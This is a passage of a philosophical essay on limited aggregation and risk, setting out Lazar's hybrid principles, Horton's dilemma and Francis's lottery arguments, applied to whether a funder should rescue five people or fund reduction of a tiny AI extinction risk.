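People sometimes react to a ranking of treatments as if it were an insult. In 1990, officials setting priorities for Medicaid in Oregon, the public health programme for people on low incomes, recommended putting capping teeth ahead of treating terminal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. Voorhoeve reports that the public was outraged. The economist and philosopher Daniel Hausman attributed the outrage to compassion for the people who would die, but Voorhoeve thinks compassion and respect both played a part. The example concerns a trivial benefit, though, and it is harder to guess how people would have reacted if the money had gone to protecting a very large population from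 a small risk of death.

It is also unclear what the insult consists of. Tomlin complains that within a single paragraph Kamm objects to *saving* the wrong people, to *attending to* them and to *considering* them. Curran mentions a similar debate over whether respect forbids us even to think about the weaker claims while we decide, or only forbids us to make them part of our reason for leaving the stronger claim unmet. The stricter rule would prevent a funder from even multiplying 8 billion by one in a billion, while the milder rule would allow the calculation but not its use to justify letting the five die.

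Curran and Francis apply the test to small risks of death and disagree. Curran is inclined to think that weighing other people's minuscule risks against one person's large risk of death disrespects that person, because it fails to take seriously how much they stand to lose. Francis thinks the answer depends on why a claim is small. Weighing minor headaches against a death is plausibly disrespectful. But if a rescuer protects the eight million New Yorkers and leaves the hundred Texans to die, Francis cannot see any disrespect to the Texans, even if the choice is wrong.

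Curran and Francis differ because they describe the smaller claim in different ways. Curran looks at how much each person's prospects improve, or at whether the funder can expect to save anyone, while Francis looks at what people will lose if the worst happens. Suppose the funder has to explain the grant to the five. The funder could accurately tell them that they will die so that everybody else can have an extra 1.3 seconds, or that there was a chance of everyone dying and the money went towards preventing it. The first explanation sounds much more insulting than the second.

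We can test these answers by changing the numbers. It would be outrageous for the funder to let one of the five die in order to remove a one-in-a-billion risk from a single healthy person, even though one person's life is at risk on each side. But the funder's mistake may have been to give the healthy person's claim too much weight, rather than to count it at all. Limited aggregationists believe that the insult remains however many people with headaches we add, but it seems to fade as we add people at risk of death, and by the time there are eight million New Yorkers, Francis's reaction is the more natural one.

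However, this reaction may just follow from what we already think about the choice. Someone who thinks protecting the New Yorkers is reasonable will not find the choice insulting, while someone who thinks it wastes the Texans' lives probably will. If our sense of insult depends on whether we think the smaller claims deserve weight, we can't use it to decide whether they do.

### Relevant to which claim?

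Both tests compare a claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, and in Tomlin's example of the added groups, this made mild impairments count on one side but not on the other. This unequal treatment can also change which side wins. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one person facing death. We then add one case of mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The single case counts because its strongest competitor is a severe impairment, while the billion don't count because they compete with a death. The one added case can therefore tip the balance against ten severe impairments and a billion mild ones.

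An obvious remedy is to judge whether each person's claim counts by comparing it with the strongest claim on either side. Tomlin tests this with a lifeboat crew who can reach either a hundred people facing mild impairment or ten people facing severe impairment. The hundred outweigh the ten, so the crew's ethics adviser sends them to the hundred. On the way, they learn that this group also includes someone who is dying. The adviser then tells them to turn around, because the mild impairments no longer count now that a death is at stake, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death.

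Tomlin calls the dying person a "moral repellent" under this rule, because their presence leads rescuers to avoid the whole group. Tomlin tries two more complicated rules, but under each there are also cases where adding a claim to a group makes the group less worth saving. Tomlin was prepared to accept the relevance view, the form of limited aggregation that excludes irrelevant claims in this way, until finding these cases.

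The grant case avoids both problems, but Tomlin gives another example closer to a real budget. A hospital trust has a million dollars and can save a dying patient at minimal cost. It could also treat some people facing severe impairment, which would be extremely expensive, or cheaply treat a very large number facing mild impairment. If only claims relevant to the death count, the mild impairments don't. The trust then saves the dying patient and spends the rest on a few expensive treatments, even though treating the mild impairments would do more good and they are relevant to severe impairment. This doesn't help the dying patient, who is saved either way. Likewise, if a funder could rescue the five cheaply and had money left over, it would be strange if their claims still counted against spending the rest on the grant.

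### Comparing claims locally

In *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019), Tadros argues that a small claim can count in one comparison but not in another. On his view, preventing many small harms may be unable to count against preventing a much larger one. But it can still counterbalance other reasons for choosing the option that prevents the larger harm, and so help to justify not choosing it.

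Tadros presents this as a view about larger and smaller harms. To apply it to chances, we must also assume that we discount claims by the probability of harm before comparing them, an assumption we should not attribute to Tadros. A one-in-100,000 chance of death then gives rise to a claim of strength 0.001, the same as a headache. Suppose we can either save a man's life and cure a million headaches, or remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death from each of 8 billion people. The second option would avert 80,000 expected deaths.

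| Claims | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 100 | None |
| Headaches | 1,000 in total | None |
| One-in-100,000 risks of death | None | 8 million in total |

We may weigh the risks against the headaches, and the risks easily outweigh them. But we may not weigh the risks against the man's death, and nothing else on the same side as the risks can match his death, so we should choose the first option. In this case, the local test gives the same result as a test that excludes the risks.

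The answers differ if the second option would also save somebody's life. The two deaths then balance, and under the local test, the risks outweigh the headaches, so we should choose the second option. If we instead compare every claim with the strongest claim on the other side, both the headaches and the risks drop out, and the options tie. The local answer seems clearly better, because it would be perverse to toss a coin when one option would avert 80,000 more expected deaths than the other.

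But the test makes much less difference for risks as small as those in the grant case, which are too weak to count even against a headache. Suppose each option would save one life, but the first would also cure a single headache and the second would also make the grant. We would then choose the first option because it cures the headache.

Tomlin's main worry about local views is similar. On these views, whether to save a life, or even hundreds of thousands of lives, can depend on whether one person has a mild headache. Kamm's verdict about the sore throat was meant to rule this out. Tomlin also points out that there may be more than one way to pair off the claims, which may lead to different verdicts. Van Gils, partly with Tomlin, has since developed a more precise local view that matches claims in sequence.

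### Horton's dilemma

In *Always Aggregate*, Horton (2018) argues that every form of limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. Hart (2024) restates the dilemma with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. A director can send resources to Ward A, where one man is dying, or to another ward, where a thousand people will each lose a finger. Hart assumes that a lost finger is not relevant to a death, so the director chooses Ward A. Just before the resources leave, a hundred people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in the other ward.

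Ward A has gained more patients, with stronger claims, so the case for helping it should have become stronger. But some local views now favour the other ward. On these views, we first compare the five limbs with the death, and the limbs outweigh it. We then compare the thousand fingers with the hundred cases of paraplegia, to which fingers are relevant, and the fingers outweigh those too. Hart agrees with Horton that this result is devastating for any view that implies it.

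A view can avoid it by continuing to favour Ward A, but Horton thinks this leads to another problem when the same patients are split across four wards. The five people losing limbs in Ward B have priority over the dying man in Ward A, and the thousand people losing fingers in Ward D have priority over the hundred facing paraplegia in Ward C. But if the hospital merges A with C and B with D, we have to favour the patients in A and C, even though B had priority over A and D had priority over C.

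Hart replies that no form of limited aggregation can escape this second problem. If we compare the wards the other way round, the dying man has priority over the fingers, and the hundred cases of paraplegia have priority over the five limbs, so we should now choose A and C. Whichever merged ward we choose, we contradict one of these pairs of verdicts. Since every limited aggregationist has to accept that, they may as well reject the views that have the first problem.

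Hart also thinks we can accept this result, because combining things often changes their value. A DVD is worth less to someone who already has the film on Blu-ray, and a football team with better individual players can lose to a team that plays well together. Limited aggregationists already believe that claims interact, since a claim against death can make a claim against losing a finger irrelevant. This is a fair defence of their consistency, but a weaker reason for outsiders to accept the result, because the interaction between claims is the part of the theory that critics find hard to believe.

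The problem also arises when every claim is against death and only the chances differ. Suppose we discount claims first and set the threshold at one fifth:

| Group | People | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| B | 5 | 25% | 1.25 |
| C | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| D | 1,000 | 12.5% | 125 |

If a funder chooses between A and B, and separately between C and D, all the claims are relevant and the funder should protect B and D. If the funder has to make a single decision to protect either A and C or B and D, the claims in D are too weak to count against the certain death in A, so the funder should protect A and C. Deciding separately would avert about 126 expected deaths, compared with 51 for a single decision about the same people.

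## Principles that use both measures

The *ex ante* reading goes wrong when many people each run a small risk, since it would let a trillion Andromedans die to save one man's hand. The *ex post* reading has trouble with activities such as driving, which benefit nearly everyone a little and are sure to kill somebody. Because these faults differ, a principle that used both measures might avoid them. Lazar tried to construct one in 2018. Critics had argued that nobody could extend limited aggregation to risky choices, so one workable extension would answer them.

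### Four requirements

Lazar draws from these critics four judgments that an extension should respect:

1. Small risks of a harm can add up against a larger risk of a comparable harm. Suppose we can spare Xavier a 50% chance of death or spare each person in a crowd a one-in-ten-million chance. Once the crowd has more than five million people, protecting it averts more expected deaths, and we should do so.
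2. Headaches cannot outweigh a high risk of death, however many there are. If Xavier has a 90% chance of dying, he still comes first.
3. Headaches can outweigh a low enough risk of death. Ibuprofen has rare side effects that could make a driver lose control and hit a bystander, yet people may take it for a headache and then drive.
4. We may sometimes begin a long series of small risks even though somebody will probably die before it ends. We plant trees beside highways because they look nice, knowing that sooner or later one of them will contribute to a fatal accident.

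Without the judgment about high risks, limited aggregation would apply only when a death was certain, and deaths are almost never certain. The judgment about series answers a puzzle set out in Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013). It seems wrong to cure many people's headaches rather than save someone's life, but not wrong to expose one person to a tiny risk of death to cure that person's headache. Yet if we do this for enough people, we'll probably end up with one death and a great many cured headaches.

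Some limited aggregationists will reject the judgment about series because they think no number of headaches can outweigh a high probability that someone will die, whoever it is. Lazar advises them to adopt a purely *ex post* principle and find some other way to permit driving. Readers who sided with Reibetanz about the labourers in the minefield may belong in this group.

### What one person must give up for many

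Lazar starts with a principle for choices whose outcomes we know, called Maximise Satisfaction of Claims. Lazar uses *interest* for what other writers call a claim, and keeps "claim" for a special protection that some interests have. Leaving a protected interest unmet wrongs the person to some degree, even when it is the right thing to do. Under this principle, we should satisfy the greatest sum of protected interests. Unprotected interests matter only when the protected ones are tied or nobody has any. We may then do whatever produces the most well-being, giving extra weight to the worse off if we think they deserve it.

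Lazar uses duties of rescue to decide which interests have protection, much as Voorhoeve does in his test. Suppose Xavier is dying and Yolanda is one of a crowd with headaches. She would have a duty to put up with her headache to save his life, so her interest is irrelevant to his, and so is everyone else's in the crowd. Since no relevant interest opposes Xavier's, his interest has protection and Yolanda's doesn't.

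But Voorhoeve compares people only one at a time, whereas Lazar then adds up the relevant interests on the other side and asks whether a person would have to give way to all of them together. You don't have to give up both your legs to save one stranger's leg, but Lazar thinks you would have to if it saved enough strangers from losing a leg each. But you would never have to give up your life to prevent headaches, because each headache is irrelevant and is left out of the sum.

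Adding across people matters even more when there is risk. Suppose we can either prevent Yolanda's headache or remove a one-in-a-million chance of death from each of ten million people. She might not have to suffer a headache to spare any one of them that risk. But together they face ten expected deaths, and she would surely have to suffer a headache to avert those. If we could compare her with only one person at a time, we could not consider whether she should suffer it for all of them together.

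Francis thinks respect for the separateness of persons requires that a claim's relevance not depend on how many equally strong claims it competes with. Lazar gives this up, since whether Yolanda's interest counts under Lazar's principle can depend on the number of people on the other side. Lazar isn't a contractualist and thinks ordinary duties of rescue are sensitive to numbers anyway. This seems right, because someone might reasonably refuse to run a 5% risk of death for one stranger but not for a thousand.

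The change also helps with an oddity in Voorhoeve's view, on which the mere option of saving a life can affect which of two other groups we should help. Halstead pointed out that a rescuer might then have to pay to find out whether a life was at stake, while knowing they would not save it. Suppose enough people would lose their legs to outweigh one death. Lazar reasons that since a death far outweighs a lost finger, these lost legs must far outweigh a lost finger too. People who stand to lose a finger therefore have no protection whether or not anyone is dying, and the rescuer saves the legs in both cases.

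This doesn't remove the problem entirely. If a large enough group will lose fingers and an even larger one will have headaches, it may be that nobody has protection, not even people who will lose a leg. The rescuer should then cure the headaches. But if it becomes impossible to save the fingers, the people losing legs regain their protection and the rescuer should help them instead. Lazar replies that our choices express respect or disrespect even to people we don't help, so their presence can affect whom we should help.

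### Why taking expected values fails

The standard way to extend a theory to risky choices is to give each possible outcome a value, multiply that value by the outcome's probability and add up the results. Lazar tries this on a choice between sparing Xavier a 99% risk of death and sparing a billion people a 10% risk of a minor headache. In the table, either all billion people have the headache or none do. Saving Xavier's life is worth 1,000,000, and curing a headache is worth 1, or nothing if Xavier's life is also at stake.

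| | Both ill | Only Xavier ill | Only the crowd ill | Nobody ill | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9.9% | 89.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | |
| Treat Xavier | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Treat the crowd | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

(Lazar's manuscript has 999,000 for treating Xavier, apparently a slip, but the crowd wins either way.)

So we should treat the crowd, although Xavier will almost certainly die and there is only one chance in a thousand that the headaches count at all. However close Xavier's risk gets to 100%, we should still treat a large enough crowd. The calculation gives headaches no weight in outcomes where Xavier is ill, but it averages across outcomes, so headaches in one can outweigh a death in another, as the sore throats did in *Uncertain Rescue*. Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach have defended a different expected-value approach,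 but here Lazar builds risk into the interests themselves.

### Where each measure fails alone

A purely *ex ante* version fails the requirement about comparable harms, because under it we would have to spare Xavier his 50% risk of death no matter how many people each faced a one-in-ten-million risk.

The *ex post* version does better at first. Suppose one option leaves Xavier with a one-in-100,000 chance of dying and the other leaves each person in a crowd with a 90% chance of a headache. In the outcome where Xavier dies, headaches are irrelevant to his loss, so he has protection. In an outcome where Yolanda, one of the crowd, gets a headache, we weigh it against Xavier's death, discounted by its probability because he would very probably have lived anyway. Lazar thinks nobody would have to suffer a headache to avert a hundred-thousandth of an expected death, so Yolanda has protection too.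 We then discount the protected interests on both sides and add them up. If the crowd is large enough, we should prevent the headaches.

But suppose this choice will come up 100,000 times, with different people each time, and we have to decide about the whole series now. The series involves one expected death. Anyone would be required to suffer a headache to avert that, so the people with headaches lose their protection, while the people at risk of death keep theirs. The principle therefore forbids the series, even though it permits each choice on its own.

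Lazar regards this as paralysing because it would rule out many construction projects, and even driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate. A defender might reply that a series is permissible when each of its steps is, but would then need a theory of how the permissibility of the steps is connected to that of the series.

### Hybrid I

Lazar thinks our duties of rescue already combine the two measures. Suppose terrorists are about to attack a subway station and an airport departure lounge. More people pass through the subway, so each of them runs a smaller risk, but each attack will kill a hundred people on average. If you could stop one of the attacks by risking your own life, the risk you would have to take seems to depend on the hundred deaths, and hardly at all on how widely the risk is spread. We measure the burden on you by your chance of dying, but we measure the good you would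 do by the harm other people would otherwise suffer.

Lazar's first combined principle, Hybrid I, turns this into a procedure. For each person affected, we do the following:

1. Measure how much the choice changes that person's expected well-being.
2. List the harms that people on the other side might suffer, at full size. Drop any harm that someone would have to accept in order to spare another person the loss in step 1.
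3. Discount the remaining harms by their probabilities and add them up.
4. Ask whether someone would have to accept the loss in step 1 to avert this total. If not, the person has a protected interest.

We then choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of protected interests, measured as in step 1. If nobody has a protected interest, we choose by expected well-being.

If Xavier has a 90% chance of dying, we exclude the headaches at step 2 and he has protection. The people with headaches have no protection, because anyone would have to put up with a headache to avert nine-tenths of an expected death. We should therefore help Xavier.

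If Xavier's risk is only one in 10,000, Lazar thinks nobody would have to suffer a headache to spare him from it, so the headaches still count. Some people might disagree about this figure, but the argument would also work with a smaller one. Lazar also thinks that Xavier would have to accept such a risk to prevent nine million headaches. Xavier then has no protection, while the people with headaches do, so we should help them.

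If the same choice recurs 10,000 times with different people, the people with headaches lose their protection, as in the *ex post* version, because one death is expected on the other side. But each person at risk of death also has no protection, because their own chance of dying is still only one in 10,000. We therefore go by expected well-being, and enough headaches can justify the series. We get the same answer whether we decide one step at a time or all at once.

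Hybrid I does less well with comparable harms. Suppose again that Xavier has a 50% chance of death and each person in a crowd has a one-in-ten-million chance. The possible deaths in the crowd are all relevant to his, so at some number of expected deaths, he would have to accept his risk to avert them. Lazar doesn't know whether that number is ten, a hundred or a thousand. If it's a hundred and the crowd faces ninety-nine expected deaths, Xavier still has protection and nobody in the crowd does. Under Hybrid I, we should then avert half an expected death instead of ninety-nine. This improves on the *ex ante* version, in which no crowd is large enough, but Lazar still finds it too wasteful.

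### Hybrid II

Lazar's preferred principle, Hybrid II, also compares the total of all the protected interests that an option would satisfy with the relevant expected harm on the other side. If the expected harm is greater, it defeats those interests, and they no longer settle the choice. When no undefeated interests remain, we decide by expected well-being.

In Lazar's example, Xavier has a 50% chance of death and ten million other people each have a one-in-a-million chance. That is half an expected death on his side and ten on theirs. Lazar thinks Xavier would not be required to take a 50% chance of death to avert ten expected deaths, so he has protection. Each of the others would be required to accept a one-in-a-million risk to help him, so none of them has protection. Under Hybrid I, we should help Xavier. Under Hybrid II, the ten expected deaths defeat his interest, so we should protect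 the ten million.

Hybrid II gives the same answer as full aggregation whenever the harms on both sides are comparable. It differs only when lesser harms compete with one person's high risk of a much greater harm. Lazar grants that one could state roughly the same rule in a sentence, but argues that Hybrid II also explains which cases are exceptions and why.

Hybrid II, unlike the original principle, lets unprotected interests outweigh protected ones. This leaves a gap in the explanation, because if the ten million people's interests are weighty enough to outweigh Xavier's, one would expect them to be protected too. Lazar answers that protection is a matter of respect, which depends on what we know. You could probably prevent a murder in Brazil by phoning the right person, but you aren't failing in a duty of rescue, because you have no idea whom to call. Lazar admits that this part of the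 view needs more argument. The comparison is not very close, since your ignorance in the Brazil case prevents you from helping, whereas we know how to help the ten million but not who would die.

In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton argues from cases of risk that no view of this kind can be adequate, and concludes that we should accept full aggregation. Hybrid II already accepts much of what full aggregation implies. It does not prevent a large number of tiny risks from outweighing one dying person's claim, so it will not satisfy someone drawn to limited aggregation for that protection.

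### Applying the hybrids to the grant

Lazar doesn't discuss extinction, but we can apply both principles to the grant case. To begin with, suppose that the grant removes a one-in-a-billion risk and that there is no other danger from AI. On the invented scale, Hybrid I gives these results:

| | Each of the five | Each of the 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the person's own prospects | 100 | 0.0000001 |
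| Relevant harm on the other side, discounted | 800 | 500 |
| Would the person have to give way? | Plausibly not | Yes |
| Protected interest? | Yes | No |

Hardly anyone thinks we must give up our lives to save eight strangers. If Lazar is right that Xavier need not take a 50% chance of death to avert ten expected deaths, then none of the five has to accept certain death to avert eight. Everyone else, however, would have to accept a one-in-a-billion risk to save five lives. The protected interests therefore total 500 for the rescue and 0 for the grant, so the funder should rescue the five.

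Unlike the *ex ante* reading, Hybrid I would favour the grant if it averted enough deaths. Suppose morality requires a person to die if that would avert a thousand expected deaths. A grant that lowered the risk by one in eight million would avert that many, so the five would lose their protection. Nobody else would gain protection, and the funder would decide by expected well-being and make the grant. If, as some people think, morality never requires anyone to die for others, the five keep their protection however much good the grant would do.

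As it stands, Hybrid II favours the grant. The five have protected interests worth 500, but the relevant expected harm on the other side is 800, which defeats them. The funder then compares eight expected deaths with five. Lazar lets people who want to give priority to concentrated risks build that into the weights, and the rescue would win if the five's interests counted for more than 1.6 times as much. But Lazar's own view is that spreading a risk more widely should at most break ties.

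Both results depend on the simplifying assumption about other dangers. Lazar states the hybrids for choices in which one group or the other is at risk, but not both, and in the examples, whichever group we help is safe from the harm in question. The grant, however, doesn't make anyone safe. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the five face that risk too, and the grant barely changes it.

This could badly distort the calculation. Lazar measures a person's loss in an outcome by how that person would probably have fared under the other option. Suppose the funder rescues the five and AI later kills everyone. If we assume the grant would have given everyone a fresh 90% chance of survival, each victim seems to have lost 90 points. Multiplying this by the 10% chance of catastrophe gives 9 points each, or 72 billion in all, which is equivalent to 720 million deaths, even though the grant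 averts only eight.

Lazar says that we should hold fixed any facts in an outcome that would affect what happened under the other option. If we hold fixed whatever determines whether the grant would work, the grant makes no difference in nearly all the catastrophes, and the total returns to 800. This seems the natural way to extend the principles, but it goes beyond the cases for which Lazar states them.

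Expected deaths may also be the wrong measure for an all-or-nothing risk. The hybrids treat such a risk exactly like 8 billion separate risks, because the discounted total is 800 in both cases. Curran would object that the funder can expect several people to die for lack of the grant only if the risks are separate.

Lazar's example of the two attacks doesn't answer this objection, since both attacks will kill large numbers of people. Suppose one attack instead had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a hundred million people and would otherwise kill nobody. This also comes to a hundred expected deaths, but it is much less obvious that you would have to run the same risk to stop it.

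### Do the hybrids inherit the old problems?

Steuwer doubts the hybrid approach for a more general reason. The approach has an *ex post* component, so it is doubtful if the *ex post* view is implausible. But the hybrids use that component differently, and applying them to the three rescues that caused trouble earlier shows how much this matters.

These principles handle *Uncertain Rescue* well. Anne has a 99% chance of being alive, so her change in prospects is worth 99. We compare the sore throats with this figure, not with her claim in the one state where she is already dead, so they don't count, however many there are. The principles also handle *Desperate Rescue* well. If Anne's chance of being alive is one in a million, her prospects change by only 0.0001. Other people's chronic pain is then relevant, and if enough of them are in pain, their claims outweigh hers.

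In the harder case, *Anonymous Rescue*, each of the 10,000 passengers has a one-in-20,000 chance of being the survivor. Each passenger's prospects therefore change by only 0.005, and none of them has protection against a large group of people who would each receive a benefit worth 1. The people in that group have no protection either, since the relevant harm on the ship comes to 50. The choice therefore depends on expected well-being, and fifty-one small benefits are enough to justify abandoning the ship. If the captain were the only possible survivor, with the same 50% chance, the captain would have protection and no number of small benefits would be enough.

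This is the bias towards identified victims that *ex post* views were meant to remove, so the hybrids' main weakness comes from their *ex ante* side. Lazar accepts a similar result. If we know that one person in a billion will die but not which one, nobody has a protected interest, and enough headaches can outweigh the death.

For the same reason, enough headaches can outweigh the grant. Suppose the alternative is to cure a million headaches, worth 1,000 on the invented scale. Nobody on either side has protection, so the funder compares 1,000 with 800 and cures the headaches, even if the 8 billion risks are separate and about eight people will die. Lazar can reply that we run such risks for trivial benefits whenever we build a road. But many people adopt limited aggregation because they think no number of headaches can be worth even one life, and the hybrids preserve that view only when a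 particular person's risk is high.

### Choosing the measure to fit the case

Lazar applies both measures to every choice. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that different choices call for different measures. When we know that people's interests conflict, we should normally use the *ex post* measure. We should use the *ex ante* measure when everyone's claims favour the same option. Walen also allows it when their claims come close enough to doing so that one group should waive its claims for the sake of the others.

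Frick's Vaccine 2 shows why this is attractive. The vaccine will fail to protect about a thousand children, who will die of the virus and so seem to have strong *ex post* claims against our choosing it. But before anyone receives it, it is the best option for every child. Francis, citing Walen, notes that people who stand to gain from a package of benefits and risks might withdraw their claims against the risks. We can then judge the vaccine *ex ante* and allow it. In Horton's case, a villain threatens either one person's hand or the lives of ten people out of ten billion, so the interests conflict. If we judge that case *ex post*, we can save the ten lives. Walen's approach seems able to give the more attractive answer in both cases.

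Risks from AI could fall on either side of this line. Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new AI system that would improve medical care for everyone but might also kill everyone. If the system improved every person's prospects overall, their claims would align, as they do with the vaccine. In practice, their claims might conflict, because a woman who will die within a year unless somebody finds a cure has more reason to accept the danger than a healthy child does.

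If nobody knew who the five were, the grant would be in everyone's interest, so it would also be a case of aligned claims. But in the original case, the five know they will die without the rescue. They have no duty to waive their claims, since nobody has to accept certain death to spare other people a one-in-a-billion risk. This looks like a known conflict, to which the *ex post* measure applies. For an all-or-nothing risk, however, *ex post* principles have different implications depending on whether they discount claims before or after testing them for relevance.

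Perhaps the 8 billion should waive their claims instead. Each of them would have a duty to run a one-in-a-billion risk to save a life. If that duty settles the matter, no conflict remains and the *ex ante* measure favours the rescue. But when a single risk threatens everybody at once, a duty that each person has alone may not apply to all of them together. We would have to decide whether it does before using Walen's distinction to choose a measure for the grant.

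Walen adds that policy-makers may need neither measure if they are only affirming that people's individual choices are permissible. Letting people drive to the shops might be an example. When they regulate to address a problem that arises at the level of society, they should think of themselves as performing an act at a particular time, and use whichever measure suits that act. A risk that one company's system will kill everybody seems to call for regulation of this second kind, because the company's decision is not a private choice that a government could just affirm. A regulator would have to ask whether people's claims conflict at the time of the decision, and the answer could change once it became known which patients would die for lack of the money.

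## Francis's proposal that small chances of death always count against death

Lazar combines the two measures by asking what each person would have to give up for the others, whereas Francis combines them within each claim. On Francis's view, a one-in-a-billion chance of death adds almost nothing to a total, but it always counts against someone else's certain death because the possible harm is just as bad.

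Francis assumes that limited aggregation is correct and asks what it implies about the eight million New Yorkers, who share a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, and the hundred Texans, who will certainly die. We know everyone in both groups by name. The most common *ex ante* and *ex post* views both favour the Texans, but Francis argues that each has a serious fault, and that anyone who avoids both faults must save the New Yorkers.

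### Three lotteries

The familiar objection to the *ex ante* view is that it would save Ted, the Californian, rather than eight hundred New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick out. The objection to the *ex post* view uses three more lotteries. Each has a hundred million numbered tickets, and anyone whose number comes up dies. We can either stop the lottery or spare ninety-nine million other people a broken finger. Francis assumes that a broken finger is too minor to count against a near-certain death, although ninety-nine million broken fingers add up to far more harm than one death.

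| Case | Who has to enter | Tickets each | Chance that someone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Lottery | 99 million people | 1 | 99% |
| Unfair Lottery | Ted | 99 million | 99% |
| Single-Person Fair Lottery | Bill | 1 | 1 in 100 million |

In Unfair Lottery, a limited aggregationist has to save Ted, since the broken fingers don't count. On an *ex post* view, they don't count in Fair Lottery either, because there is a 99% chance that someone will die there too. (They might count on Reibetanz's version, since the death isn't quite certain, but Francis doubts that the last 1% could matter so much.)

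In Single-Person Fair Lottery, though, we may surely prevent the broken fingers. Bill's risk is about a tenth of the risk of a fatal injury on an average car trip, and nobody thinks the danger to pedestrians makes it wrong to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital. The broken fingers must therefore count against Bill's claim.

Every entrant in Fair Lottery is in Bill's position, with one ticket out of a hundred million. Yet on the *ex post* view, a broken finger counts when Bill is the only entrant and stops counting when ninety-nine million people hold tickets like his. Francis objects that this violates the Individualist Restriction on Claims, a rule supported by respect for the separateness of persons. Under this rule, the strength and relevance of a person's claim against a risk can't depend on how many equally strong claims it competes with, so long as there is at least one.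 They also can't depend on whether we could satisfy other people's claims at the same time.

The rule still lets numbers matter when we add up the claims that count. Even a utilitarian could accept it by holding that every claim counts. It is therefore much weaker than Scanlon's requirement that people object only for reasons of their own. That requirement also governs how we settle conflicts between groups.

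Otsuka would answer that somebody in Fair Lottery will almost certainly die, and that this person has a strong claim. Francis asks who this person is. Suppose it is Bill, and that he holds the same fatal ticket when he enters alone. If his claim is strong in both lotteries because his ticket will be drawn, we would have to know the result of the draw before deciding whether to help him. If his claim is strong only when other people enter too, its strength depends on them, which the rule forbids.

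One could reply that the draw is truly random, so somebody has the strong claim but there is no fact yet about who. Francis answers by considering the entrants one at a time. When Bill enters alone, he definitely has only a weak claim, since otherwise it would be unsettled whether we may drive to hospital. By the rule, his claim is just as weak in Fair Lottery, and so is every other ticket holder's. If only particular people can have claims, then nobody has the strong one.

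This argument does not rule out the kind of *ex post* view that tests claims inside each state of the world, which favours the grant. That procedure compares people one to one in every state, so it follows the rule. But in Unfair Lottery there is a 1% chance that Ted survives, and in that state the broken fingers count. Even at a hundredth of their weight, ninety-nine million broken fingers far outweigh Ted's life, just as the sore throats outweighed Anne's.

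### From a lottery to a catastrophe

Francis uses the same rule to argue that small risks count. The argument starts with the lottery that will kill eight hundred of eight million New Yorkers, where we should save the eight million from the lottery rather than save Ted from certain death. Their claims must count against Ted's, because otherwise we would have to save him. Now suppose that only one New Yorker, Joanna, enters the lottery, with the same one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying. By the rule, her claim still counts against Ted's. Finally, suppose that the other New Yorkers are in the lottery too, but either all eight million die or none of them do. Joanna's claim still counts, and so do theirs.

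The same reasoning applies to other harms, and Francis concludes that a small risk of any harm is always relevant to the certainty of that harm. On the invented scale, the New Yorkers' claims add up to 80,000 and the Texans' to 10,000, so we should save the New Yorkers.

Steuwer does not accept the judgment about the lottery. He thinks that a truly random process dooms nobody in particular, and that anyone who describes the choice as one in which eight hundred people will die has already taken the *ex post* side. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, since eight million people face a small risk and eight hundred of them will die. This is right, but it doesn't show that each New Yorker has a relevant claim. Frick could save the eight hundred for the sake of their well-being and still think their individual complaints too weak to matter. Francis answers that such an appeal to well-being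 would itself have to be a theory of limited aggregation. That makes Frick's position look unnecessary, but not inconsistent.

The judgment also concerns a risk of one in ten thousand, whereas the grant lowers a risk by one in a billion. To cover the grant, we need a lottery with smaller chances, such as one that will kill a thousand out of a trillion people. Most readers who would save the eight hundred New Yorkers rather than Ted would presumably save the thousand too. Since a claim's relevance can't depend on how many people have it, a one-in-a-billion chance of death then counts against a death whether a trillion people face that chance, 8 billion do, or only one does.

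The argument gets from the lottery to the catastrophe by way of a case in which Joanna is on her own. The change from lottery to catastrophe may look like the weakest step, because eight hundred people are sure to die in the lottery, probably nobody will die in the catastrophe, and nothing in the rule concerns how people's risks are connected. But for one person, a separate risk is the same as a shared one. If adding companions can't affect Joanna's claim, it can't matter whether they would die with her or at random.

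The more controversial step is therefore from eight million people to Joanna alone. Someone who thinks the New Yorkers' claims count only because we can expect deaths among them will deny that hers counts. It does sound strange to count one chance in ten thousand of death against a stranger's certain death, but Joanna's claim can count and still be easily outweighed. It would add only 0.01 to the total, and we would save Ted.

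Such a claim can still decide a tie. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people. Saving the first would also cure a bystander's headache, while saving the second would also remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death from another bystander. The headache doesn't count against a death but the tiny risk does, so Francis's conclusion supports saving the second person, even though the headache is ten thousand times worse in expectation. But a risk this small seems no better a reason for choosing between two dying people than the sore throat that Kamm ruled out.

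### Three kinds of strength

If a tiny risk of death is strong enough to count against a certain death, one might expect it to be strong enough to exclude a broken finger too. We could then never drive anyone to hospital. Francis avoids this result by distinguishing three things that other versions of limited aggregation treat as one:

- *Aggregative strength* is the weight that a claim adds to the total, if it counts.
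- *Relevance-retaining strength* is a claim's power to go on counting when it competes with stronger claims.
- *Irrelevance-making strength* is a claim's power to stop other claims from counting.

Francis calls the resulting theory Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance. A claim's weight and its power to exclude others both depend on how much well-being the person stands to lose in expectation. Its power to go on counting depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, with no discount for improbability. On the invented scale, the theory gives these figures:

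| Claim against | Weight in the sum | Power to go on counting | Power to exclude others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A one-in-a-billion chance of death | 0.0000001 | 100 | 0.0000001 |
| A certain headache | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With the illustrative threshold, a claim counts if its power to go on counting is at least a tenth of the greatest power to exclude among the claims on the other side. We then add up the weights of the claims that count.

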